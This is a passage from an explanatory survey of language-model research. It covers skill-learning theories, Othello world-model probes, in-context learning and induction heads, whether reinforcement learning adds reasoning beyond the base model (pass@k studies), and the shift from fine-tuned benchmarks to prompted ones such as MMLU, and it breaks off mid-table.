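The evidence from real text is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. The loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. They suggest that this is because most tokens depend on several skills. That makes the theory hard to refute, since both sudden and gradual improvement fit it, and they concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They also grouped 10,000 tokens by the weight changes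 that would most improve each prediction, and many groups looked like real skills, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. The theory implied that group sizes should fall with rank as a power law with exponent −1.08. They measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the theory but also with many other exponents.

Later work has kept the idea of separate skills but revised the order in which networks learn them. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the original theory predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) account for a skill's difficulty as well as its frequency. They define its priority as the share of examples that need it divided by how hard it is to learn given the skills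 already in place. For instance, a network that has to compute $x^8$ may do better to learn squaring first and apply it three times.

On a set of 64 bit-counting tasks like those above, Minniti and colleagues found that networks learned frequent tasks earlier, and that average loss fell 22.6 times more gradually than loss on a typical single task. They then made some tasks composites of others. When the composites were only slightly more frequent than their components, networks learned the components first. When the composites were five times as frequent, networks mostly learned the composites first, apparently without reusing the components. The mix of training data can therefore determine whether a model learns a reusable skill or a shortcut.

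The most direct test in large models is *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which followed nine models of 410 million to 13 billion parameters through up to a trillion tokens of pretraining. It tested them on 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 composite tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". The order in which tasks reached a fixed accuracy was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, even between families trained on different data. Composites mostly came after their parts. But a composite is usually harder than its parts, so it would tend to cross a fixed threshold later even if every task improved gradually. The agreement between models also disappeared when Liu and colleagues set the threshold relative to each model's best score. And their checkpoints were about 20 billion tokens apart, too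 far to show whether models learned each skill suddenly. The study is therefore better evidence that models learn skills in a common order than that skills are all-or-nothing.

### Combinations of skills

Ordinary sentences mix several skills. Winograd's sentence needs pronoun resolution, an understanding of "because" and some knowledge of what councils and demonstrators do. Arora and Goyal build their theory on this mixing. It rests on four main assumptions:

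- Each piece of text requires $k$ skills, drawn at random from a large fixed set.
- Multiple-choice questions inserted into the text, such as "Who feared violence?", can test whether a model understands it.
- The model's average loss on these questions stays close to its excess loss on the text, within a factor of about 1.1.
- The excess loss falls with scale in the way that scaling laws describe.

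Competence at a skill means the share of questions the model gets right in pieces that need the skill. Suppose the model makes mistakes in a share $\theta$ of all pieces. These mistakes could in principle pile up on a few skills and leave the model hopeless at them. Random mixing limits how far this can go, because every faulty piece involves $k$ skills and most of them will be skills the model usually applies correctly. Arora and Goyal prove that, when there are very many skills and pieces, at least a share $1-w$ of the skills have an error rate of at most $m\theta$ whenever

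$$H(\theta) < k\,\theta\,D(mw\,\|\,w).$$

Here $H(\theta)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $\theta$. $D(x\,\|\,w)$ is the excess loss from the first formula in this section when a yes-or-no event has true probability $x$ and a model gives it probability $w$. If each piece needs 8 skills and the model fails on 10% of pieces, the condition guarantees that at least 80% of skills have an error rate below about 31%. If each piece needs 16 skills, the bound falls to about 24%, so text that needs more skills per piece gives a stronger guarantee at the same loss.

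The argument extends to combinations of skills if the pieces of text are joined at random into pairs. A pair is faulty if either half is, so joining at most doubles the share of faults, and halving the excess loss offsets this. The same theorem then applies to pairs of skills. Under Hoffmann's scaling law, ten times the parameters and ten times the data, which together take a hundred times the compute, roughly halve the excess loss. The larger model should then be as good at pairs of skills as the smaller one was at single skills. A second hundredfold increase in compute extends this to groups of four, and a third to groups of eight. With 10,000 skills there are about $10^{32}$ ordered groups of eight, while a large training set has around $10^{13}$ tokens. Most combinations can't have occurred in training, so a model that handles most of them must have generalised.

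The theory's third assumption already ties loss to understanding, so the theory doesn't explain that link. It adds that competence at combinations of skills comes almost as easily as competence at the individual skills. Its guarantees hold only for text like the training text. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports that, outside that condition, models that performed two skills almost perfectly in separate calls usually failed when they had to apply both in one call. On tasks with digits, average accuracy was 88.2% to 100% with two calls and 0.9% to 6.4% with one. When the same digit skills were combined with operations they had been paired with in training, median accuracy was 100%. This fits the idea that mixing skills during training matters, but those operations were also of a different kind, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

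### What a model learns from the moves of a game

Both theories assume that a model learns something like the skills a person would name. Board games allow a more direct check, because researchers know exactly what produced the sequences. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT model on 20 million random games of Othello, in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip each other's discs. The model received only lists of moves, one token per move, without the board or the rules. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. Li and colleagues also removed from the training set every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. The error rate on ordinary games was still only 0.02%, so the model had not simply memorised games.

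Li and colleagues then trained small classifiers, called probes, to identify the state of each square from the model's internal activations. The best probes were wrong about 1.7% of squares, compared with roughly 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model might not use it. To test this, they altered the activations until the probe classified a disc as the other colour, then checked whether the model's predicted moves became those that would be legal on the altered board. On positions that can arise in play, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if they had not changed. The method worked equally well on positions no legal game can reach.

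These first probes had to be nonlinear. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found a simpler encoding, in which the model represents each disc as belonging to the player to move or the opponent, not as black or white. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard repeated the training with seven kinds of language model. With the full set of random games, all seven made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time, but the error rate was about 3% to 6% when they had to produce two moves in a row. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) describes similar findings for chess.

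But a model can encode the board and still not rely on it when it learns something new. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave every board position an arbitrary label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned models on a few labelled games, and looked at how they labelled the rest. Two different games that lead to the same board should get the same label. The models tended to generalise according to which moves were legal next, a property that many boards share. Vafa and colleagues found a similar failure in physics. They trained a model on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted new ones accurately, then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet. The predicted forces did not follow Newton's law of gravitation, and the law they implied changed with the sample of data.

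These results agree with the Othello findings if next-token training reliably captures what prediction needs and captures the rest less reliably. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) traces how this happens. The internal vector at each position gets a training signal directly from the next token, and also from later tokens, because later positions draw on it through attention. Since all positions share the same weights, a feature that the model learns where it is useful also appears where it isn't. In an Othello model, squares that did not affect the next legal moves got no measurable direct signal. They still got some signal through later tokens and shared weights, but the model represented them less accurately than the squares that did affect those moves. When Rofin and colleagues blocked the signal from later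 tokens, small models could no longer learn a task that required preparing information several tokens ahead. Next-token training therefore also rewards computation that helps predict later tokens.

### Tracing answers to training documents

Researchers have no known board to look for in a model trained on ordinary text, but they can investigate which documents an answer depends on. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues did this for two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Ideally they would have removed a document, retrained the model, and measured the change in the probability of its answer. That would have taken far too much computation, so they used influence functions, which estimate the change from the gradients of the loss. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents for each of 40 factual and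 40 reasoning questions per model. The reasoning questions were simple mathematics, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or finding the slope of a line through two points.

The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For reasoning questions, the shares were 7.4% and zero. Missing answers don't fully explain these low shares, because Ruis and colleagues found answers to individual steps of 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in documents that ranked lower. For 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and all 20 with the larger, the top 100 documents included one that gave the procedure as a formula or as code. Documents that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even when the numbers differed, while factual questions mostly depended on separate sets of documents.

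One would expect this if the models had learned a procedure and applied it to new numbers. The main weakness is that 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, are a small sample of the pretraining data, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside it. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for such basic arithmetic, and the relevance of the top documents supports their view. The reasoning questions also came from types of problem that the models solved at least 80% of the time, so the results provide little evidence about how models reason on problems they find difficult.

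### Parrots, probable answers and planning

In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" that stitch words together according to how words usually combine, without reference to meaning. Evidence now contradicts the claim that models only repeat or reshuffle what they have read. The Othello model played legally in games absent from its training data by using an internal representation of the board, and current models have proved mathematical results that were open problems. Those current models were also trained with reinforcement learning, so their proofs don't show what prediction achieves by itself. The claim that models work without reference to meaning is harder to test. Yuan and Søgaard present their results as evidence against it, because they could match the internal representations of different Othello models without any paired examples.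 But this shows only that the models' representations are similar to one another, and a critic could reply that none of them is linked to a real board.

R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues raised a narrower objection in 2023. They argued that a model's accuracy depends on how probable the answer is as text, even in tasks where this should make no difference. For example, the rule for decoding a simple cipher is the same whether the hidden sentence is common or strange. The effect follows from training on prediction. Suppose a model's imperfect decoding favours the correct sentence by 10 to 1, but a wrong sentence is 100 times more common as text. The combined odds are then 10 to 1 for the wrong sentence. If better decoding favoured the correct sentence by 10,000 to 1, the combined odds would be 100 to 1 for the correct one. Stronger models should therefore make fewer such mistakes, but keep some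 bias where their skill is unreliable. Current models can produce new proofs, which are improbable texts, and this answers part of the objection. But success on hard problems doesn't test McCoy's claim, which is about the difference in accuracy between probable and improbable answers to the same task. Ruis and colleagues accept that reasoning can be brittle in this way.

Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan objected to the training method itself in 2024, describing a planning task in which next-token training fails. Several paths lead out from a starting point, and the model must write the one that ends at a given goal. During training the model always receives the correct path so far, so after the first step it only has to look up which point comes next. Only the first step requires planning, and the model learns nothing about it from the easy steps. With five paths, it chooses the right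 one about a fifth of the time. The signal from later tokens that Rofin and colleagues describe can't help here, because the model can predict those tokens without a plan. A model that wrote the path backwards from the goal would avoid this problem, since every step would be a lookup.

Current models get around this failure by writing out a search before committing to an answer. They are also trained with reinforcement learning, which scores the answer as a whole, so a model that gets the first step wrong receives no reward. Neither method changes what next-token prediction teaches on its own, so the objection still applies to base models on tasks like this.

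## How does a pretrained model come to do a task it was never trained for?

A base model only continues text. Given the line "What is the capital of Brazil?", it may produce another quiz question instead of an answer, because lists of questions are common on the web. A user can get an answer by writing a prompt whose natural continuation is the answer. A developer can instead post-train the model to respond to requests directly. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged, so it can draw only on what the model learned in pretraining. Post-training changes the weights, and researchers disagree about whether it adds abilities or mostly makes existing ones reliable.

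### Writing the task as text

In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on about 8 million web pages. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Alec Radford, Jeffrey Wu and colleagues tested it without any fine-tuning, a setting they called zero-shot. To get a summary, they added "TL;DR:" after a news article, because people often write this before summarizing a long text. Removing the cue lowered the average score by 6.4 points, so it did affect the model's output. But even with the cue, the summaries scored barely higher than three random sentences from the article.

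Other results were just as uneven. GPT-2 predicted the last word of a story passage 52.7% of the time, compared with 19% for the best earlier language model. On questions about a passage, it scored 55 out of 100, matching or beating three of four baseline systems trained on more than 127,000 labelled examples. But it correctly answered only 4.1% of a set of factual questions.

GPT-3, released in 2020, was over a hundred times larger than GPT-2. Its developers put worked examples in the prompt, typically 10 to 100. The table gives its scores with no examples, one example and several. The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for questions about a passage (F1) and translation (BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations).

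| Task | None | One | Several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of a story passage | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| French to English | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 |
| Two-digit addition | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Three-digit addition | 34.2 | 65.5 | 80.4 |

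Memorised sums can't explain GPT-3's arithmetic, because its developers searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17. With 32 examples per task in its prompt, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 on SuperGLUE, slightly above a fine-tuned BERT at 69.0 but far below the best fine-tuned system at 89.0.

In-context learning is the name for doing a task from instructions or examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights. Here is a prompt that relies on it:

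> France: Paris. Japan: Tokyo. Turkey: Ankara. Brazil:

A capable base model will continue with "Brasília", although nothing in the prompt names the task. The first two examples would also fit a list of largest cities. Only the third shows that the list is of capitals, because it gives Ankara for Turkey, where the largest city is Istanbul.

### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Sang Michael Xie and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into a theory in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). They suppose that every pretraining document has a hidden concept $c$, such as its topic and format, which shapes the whole text. A model that predicts such documents well has to work out the concept from the earlier tokens. Given a prompt, it does the same:

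$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{c} p(\text{answer} \mid c, \text{prompt})\; p(c \mid \text{prompt}).$$

Suppose lists of capitals are four times as common in the training text as lists of largest cities. "France: Paris" and "Japan: Tokyo" fit both kinds of list, so after these two examples the odds are still 4 to 1 in favor of capitals. The model should therefore continue "Brazil:" with "Brasília" with a probability of 0.8 and "São Paulo" with a probability of 0.2. Suppose also that 1% of entries in either kind of list are the other kind of city. A third example, "Turkey: Ankara", is then 99 times as likely in a list of capitals, and raises the odds to 396 to 1. If the third example were "Turkey: Istanbul" instead, the odds would be about 25 to 1 in favor of largest cities.

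A prompt joins unrelated examples that would rarely follow one another in ordinary text. Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the evidence from each example outweighs the confusion caused by joining them, so the model's predictions approach the best possible ones as examples accumulate. They also trained small networks on artificial text generated from five concepts. These networks learned in context, but not when all the training text came from a single concept.

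Experiments on large models give the Bayesian theory mixed support. In 2022 Sewon Min and colleagues replaced the correct labels in classification prompts with random ones and found that accuracy usually dropped by no more than five points, which makes sense if examples mainly help the model recognise a familiar task. But when Jerry Wei and colleagues systematically reversed the labels in 2023, large models often followed the reversed rule, while small ones mostly ignored it. The theory can explain both results, since reversed tasks could have a low prior probability that enough examples overcome. However, it accommodates many outcomes, and it describes what a good predictor should compute without identifying how a network computes it.

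### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, gives a more mechanical account. Each layer of a Transformer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it.

Suppose a story has introduced "Mrs Okafor" and the latest token is again "Mrs". In an earlier layer, one head has passed information from each token to the next, so the vector at "Okafor" records that "Mrs" came just before. At the second "Mrs", the induction head searches for a vector with that record, finds "Okafor" and copies it into the prediction. The induction head needs the earlier head's output, so the model must have at least two layers. This mechanism works for names that weren't in the training data, and even for repeated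 sequences of random tokens.

Exact copying can't answer the prompt about capitals, because "Brasília" isn't in it. But Olsson and colleagues also found heads that match more loosely. They gave a model a list in which each line paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, followed by a number for that combination. One head attended mostly to earlier lines with the same combination, so copying the number from those lines gives the right answer. A model could handle many classification prompts this way. To answer "Brasília", it also has to recall a fact stored in its weights.

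In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated most in-context learning. In larger models the evidence was correlational, as the heads formed during the same stretch of training in which in-context learning improved. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much easier the 500th token of a text was to predict than the 50th, which isn't the same as doing a task from examples. Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt (2025) tested how well twelve models did tasks from examples when certain heads were disabled. Accuracy depended mainly on other heads, which carry a compact representation of the task, although many of these had been induction heads earlier in training.

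Matching and inference can coexist in one model. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, trained a small Transformer on several number sequences that interrupted one another. Each sequence followed its own rule, and a label marked where it resumed. To make the first prediction after a label, the model must look up which sequence the label belongs to. After that, it can infer the rule from the resumed numbers. The model learned to continue a resumed sequence well before it learned to resume one from its label, and Daniels and colleagues found that the two predictions used entirely separate sets of connections. In checkpoints of OLMo, an open language model, the ability to continue a translation likewise appeared earlier in training than the ability to start one.

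### Can masked models do it too?

Most theory of in-context learning concerns next-token models. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, treated both training objectives together. In their setup, pretraining covers $T$ tasks with $N$ input-output pairs each, and the prompt contains $k$ pairs. A next-token model learns to predict each output from the pairs before it, and a masked model from all the other pairs. For both, the expected error beyond that of the best available predictor is at most a constant times

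$$T^{-1/s} + N^{-1/d} + k^{-1/d} + N^{-1},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions in a pair and $s$ measures the variety of tasks. More pretraining shrinks the terms in $T$ and $N$ but leaves the error from a short prompt. If the new tasks come from a different distribution, the bound gains a term proportional to the distance between the two distributions.

Equal upper bounds don't guarantee equal performance, so Liu and colleagues also trained masked and next-token models from scratch on artificial problems. In one problem, the model received pairs $(x, y)$ from an unknown linear function of 20 variables and had to predict $y$ for a new $x$. The masked model did almost exactly as well as the next-token model, and both nearly matched ordinary least squares once the prompt had more than 20 examples. The bound is far too loose to predict such accuracy from so few examples, because with $d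 = 21$, halving its prompt term would take about two million times as many.

The masked model also performed nearly as well as the next-token model on decision trees and small random neural networks. These tasks always hide the output in a fixed place, so they don't test open-ended writing, which masked models have difficulty with. The results still show that in-context learning doesn't require left-to-right training. Liu's group cites a 2024 study by David Samuel that found in-context learning in masked models of natural language.

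### Instruction tuning and checkable answers

Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on many tasks written as instructions with example answers. It usually keeps the cross-entropy loss of pretraining but computes it only on the answer tokens. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Jason Wei and colleagues tested whether this tuning also helps on new kinds of task. They tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on more than 60 datasets, leaving out every dataset of the type being tested. A model tested on entailment, for example, had seen no entailment examples during tuning. With no examples in the prompt, the tuned model beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets.

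The following year, OpenAI trained InstructGPT using both example answers and reinforcement learning on human preferences. People preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. The smaller model is unlikely to have contained more knowledge than GPT-3, so its advantage probably came from being tuned to fulfil requests.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers needs no example solutions. The model writes several attempts at a problem, and a program gives each one a reward $r$ of 1 or 0, by comparing the final answer with the correct one or by running the code against tests. Training then makes successful attempts more likely. In GRPO, a common version of the method, attempt $i$ influences the update in proportion to

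$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation are over all attempts at the same problem. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that succeeds 2% of the time will have at least one success in 15% of such groups. One that succeeds once in a million attempts will almost never get a signal.

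### Do base models catch up?

The need for an initial success suggests that this training can only favour solutions the base model already produces. To test that, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of $k = 100$ attempts is correct is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or 87%. In practice, researchers draw $n$ samples for each problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute the share of possible groups of $k$ samples that contain at least one correct one, which is $1 - \binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. They then average this share over all problems.

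The ranking of two models can change with $k$. For example, a base model might solve each of 100 problems on 2% of attempts. After reinforcement learning, it might solve 80 of them on 80% of attempts and never solve the other 20. Its pass@1 would rise from 2% to 64%, but its pass@100 would fall from 87% to 80%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In one experiment, shown in the table, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on competition mathematics and tested it on problems kept out of training.

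| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Given many attempts at each of 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, a trained model solved 19. The base model solved those 19 and four more. Lucky guesses might explain this result in mathematics, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's successful attempts on the hardest grade-school problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. The base model also overtook the trained model in programming as the number of attempts grew, and there it is nearly impossible to pass all the tests by luck.

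"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" concludes that current reinforcement learning doesn't produce new reasoning patterns and often reduces the range of problems a model can solve. The first conclusion has better support than the second, because three of the six reinforcement learning algorithms the researchers compared on the same test problems slightly exceeded the base model at 256 attempts. But their most direct evidence that the base model already contains the trained model's solutions, a comparison of the probabilities the base model gives to those solutions, used only two problems. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, raised pass@k (the share of problems solved at least once in $k$ attempts) at every value of $k$ they tried.

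One reply is that the training was too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wider mix of tasks, including logic puzzles. They reported that the trained model solved some problems that the starting model never solved, however many times they sampled it. Gains were largest where the starting model was weakest, and on some mathematics tests they too found that pass@k at large $k$ stayed level or fell. The disagreement might therefore come from the choice of tasks as much as from the length of training. It is hard to tell which when the models' pretraining data is largely unknown.

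### Studies that control the pretraining data

Later studies trained models on artificial data so that the researchers knew what pretraining had covered. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained models of 100 million parameters on arithmetic word problems requiring 2 to 10 operations. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right. On problems in that range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. When they used reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model occasionally solved, pass@128 rose on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20. This would explain why reinforcement learning did not extend what models could solve on ordinary mathematics tests, which pretraining covers heavily.

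Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of pretraining data set in a second context, such as a school instead of a zoo, and included only the simplest problems in that context. Reinforcement learning could transfer the harder skills to the second context, for problems with up to 20 operations, when that share was 1%, but not when it was 0.1% or zero.

The arrangement of pretraining material matters as well as its amount. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a model to rewrite strings of letters one rule at a time, such as turning "bae" into "bc" and then "bc" into "a". They then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the correct letter within 256 tokens. Many of the strings were too long to reduce one step at a time within that limit. During this second stage of training, the model first got better at single steps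 and later began to combine them, going straight from "bae" to "a". On the two hardest levels, the base model solved no problems in 1,024 attempts at each, while the trained model solved some in 16 attempts per problem.

When pretraining contained just as many shortening steps but rarely several in a row, the trained model never reliably found these shortcuts. Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the main experiment with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits, testing 40 circuits at each of four levels, all too long to solve step by step. With 16 attempts, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits at the four levels, while the model it started from rarely solved any with 1,024 attempts. One of the trained model's shortcuts had a form that training had never required.

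These experiments are good evidence that reinforcement learning can build procedures the base model doesn't use in practice. But the hard strings follow the same rules as the easy ones and are hard only because of the token limit. With a higher limit, the base model might have solved them slowly. The training clearly added a compressed method, but the experiments don't show that it made the problems solvable in principle.

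Reinforcement learning may not combine the parts of a solution, even when a model has already learned each part. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. The models performed each operation almost perfectly. Qu then gave them 0, 100 or 300 worked examples of sequences of two to four operations, and applied the same reinforcement learning to such sequences in each case. The table gives pass@64, in percent, before and after reinforcement learning.

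| Examples of sequences | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 → 0 | 0 → 50.0 | 0 → 0 |
| 100 | 18.0 → 48.2 | 63.3 → 99.1 | 7.3 → 32.2 |
| 300 | 89.3 → 100 | 98.7 → 99.8 | 53.3 → 97.1 |

Gemma could improve from zero because reinforcement learning had a few successes to start from. Before that training, the model had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts.

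Other work on combining skills mostly fits this pattern. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning improved pass@k at up to 512 attempts when the model had learned the separate skills. But when the model had memorised the combined task, the version without reinforcement learning caught up by 32 attempts. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), practice on combined tasks improved performance on both combined tasks and single skills, but practice on single skills didn't reliably improve performance on combined tasks.

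The negative results come from cases where the model had nothing suitable to build on. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) trained one model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, one by working backwards, and one by working either way at random. Reinforcement learning on longer puzzles taught the mixed model to choose the right method for each puzzle, and its accuracy rose to at least 95%. The single-method models levelled off at about 60% and 50%, and neither discovered the other method. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) reports that, on tasks where pretraining offers no help, reinforcement learning preserved the ability to combine steps but could not create it if the earlier fine-tuning examples had allowed shallower solutions.

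Reinforcement learning can also add little when a model has already been fine-tuned. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) first trained a model on 1,200 example solutions to a fault-diagnosis task. Reinforcement learning then added 0.22 points, too little to distinguish from zero. The model mostly repeated its remaining errors in every attempt, and the reinforcement learning method, GRPO, learns by comparing attempts, so it can't learn from a group of identical ones.

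Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* that the fine-tuning stage is what narrows a model's range. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints along the way. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on grade-school mathematics from about 2% to 18%, though it failed with some random seeds. It improved both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a checkpoint, but when applied after fine-tuning it raised pass@1 and lowered pass@32.

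This can't fully explain the results of Yue and colleagues, who also skipped fine-tuning in their mathematics experiments. A simpler explanation for the difference is that Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, while many of the earlier curves crossed only after more attempts than that. On harder mathematics, adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical and reasoning text to pretraining increased the gain from reinforcement learning much more than making the model four times larger. Even where post-training extends a model's range, pretraining seems to determine by how much.

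### What would separate the two readings?

The claim that a solution was "already in the base model" is meaningful only with a limit on the number of attempts. A language model gives every token some probability above zero, so it could in principle produce any text. Even choosing tokens at random from GPT-2's vocabulary would yield a given 100-token proof about once in $10^{470}$ attempts. A solution may also be present despite 1,024 failures in a row, which are compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.3%. Reinforcement learning can start from much rarer successes, as Gemma's did.

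Qu proposes measuring two things before training: how often the base model produces a complete solution, and how reliably it performs each step when given the preceding ones. If training only makes existing solutions more reliable, pass@1 should rise while pass@k at large $k$ barely changes. If training teaches new combinations of steps, pass@k should also rise at large $k$ on problems where the base model could perform the steps but almost never produced the whole solution. The second measurement is still unreliable, because some of Qu's models failed one operation nearly every time in isolation but used it correctly inside longer solutions.

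A convincing test would also use tasks absent from pretraining, give both models the same generous output limit, and check every step so that lucky answers don't count. It would then check whether the new procedure works on problems unlike those in training. Abdulsalam's group came closest to this, but used a tight token limit. The largest model that Yue's group tested had 32 billion parameters, and most of the controlled studies used models with 4 billion or fewer. For larger models trained on much of the web, it is hard to find a task that pretraining certainly didn't cover, so researchers have to invent notation or rules the models can't have encountered.

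## How did testing change when one model could attempt any task?

Until about 2020, researchers usually trained a model on each task before testing it, and the score measured how well the model had learned that task. A base model isn't trained for one particular task, so anyone testing it has to choose tasks, write prompts and decide what counts as a right answer. Its score reflects both what it learned in pretraining and how well the prompt and scoring method bring that out.

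### From training sets to prompts

GLUE and SuperGLUE belong to the older practice. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine English datasets in which a system classifies sentences or compares pairs of them. Each had its own training set, ranging from 634 to 393,000 examples. Researchers trained their system on these, ran it on the test questions and uploaded its outputs to a website, which averaged the nine scores. Some training sets were deliberately small, to favour models that carried knowledge over from one task to another.

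The best early baseline with no pretraining beyond word embeddings, and no training across tasks, averaged 63.7 on GLUE. By July 2019 the top system scored 88.4, above the 87.1 estimated for non-expert people. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) replaced GLUE with eight harder tasks that also had training sets, and fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT for each. Scores still depended heavily on how much labelled data a system had used. On RTE, the small entailment dataset, BERT scored 71.6%, but 79.0% if it had first trained on MultiNLI, a much larger dataset with the same kind of question.

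*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a test with no training set for each task. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, collected from free online sources such as practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Five questions per subject are set aside as examples for the prompt, and the model's weights stay fixed. GPT-3 scored 37.7% with no examples and 43.9% with up to five, so the prompt alone accounted for the gain of about six points. Guessing gives 25%. GPT-3 also didn't always apply what it could state. For example, it correctly described the usual order of arithmetic operations but continued "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3.

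BIG-Bench, which Aarohi Srivastava and several hundred co-authors released in 2022, extended this approach to more than 200 tasks, ranging from detecting figures of speech to identifying chemical elements. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), BIG-Bench also introduced two measures of how performance changes with model size: linearity, for steady improvement, and breakthroughness, for sudden jumps.

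The same dataset can test both prompted and fine-tuned models. Prompted GPT-3 and fine-tuned BERT have similar average scores on SuperGLUE, but only BERT was trained on the benchmark's tasks.

### Scoring a multiple-choice question

Suppose a prompt contains a question and four lettered options, and ends with "Answer:". The evaluator looks only at the probabilities of the four letters as the next token. Let $p_i$ be the probability of option $i$. Dividing by the total for all the options gives each option's share,

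$$\hat p_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j},$$

and the option with the largest share counts as the model's answer. Accuracy is the proportion of questions on which that answer is correct, so a single question contributes either 1 or 0. The Brier score uses the shares themselves:

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_i (y_i - \hat p_i)^2,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. It runs from 0, for complete confidence in the right option, to 2, for complete confidence in a wrong one.

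In the following example, the only change is that the correct option's probability rises from 0.12 to 0.15.

| Option | Probability before | Share before | Probability after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.12 | 0.400 | 0.15 | 0.455 |
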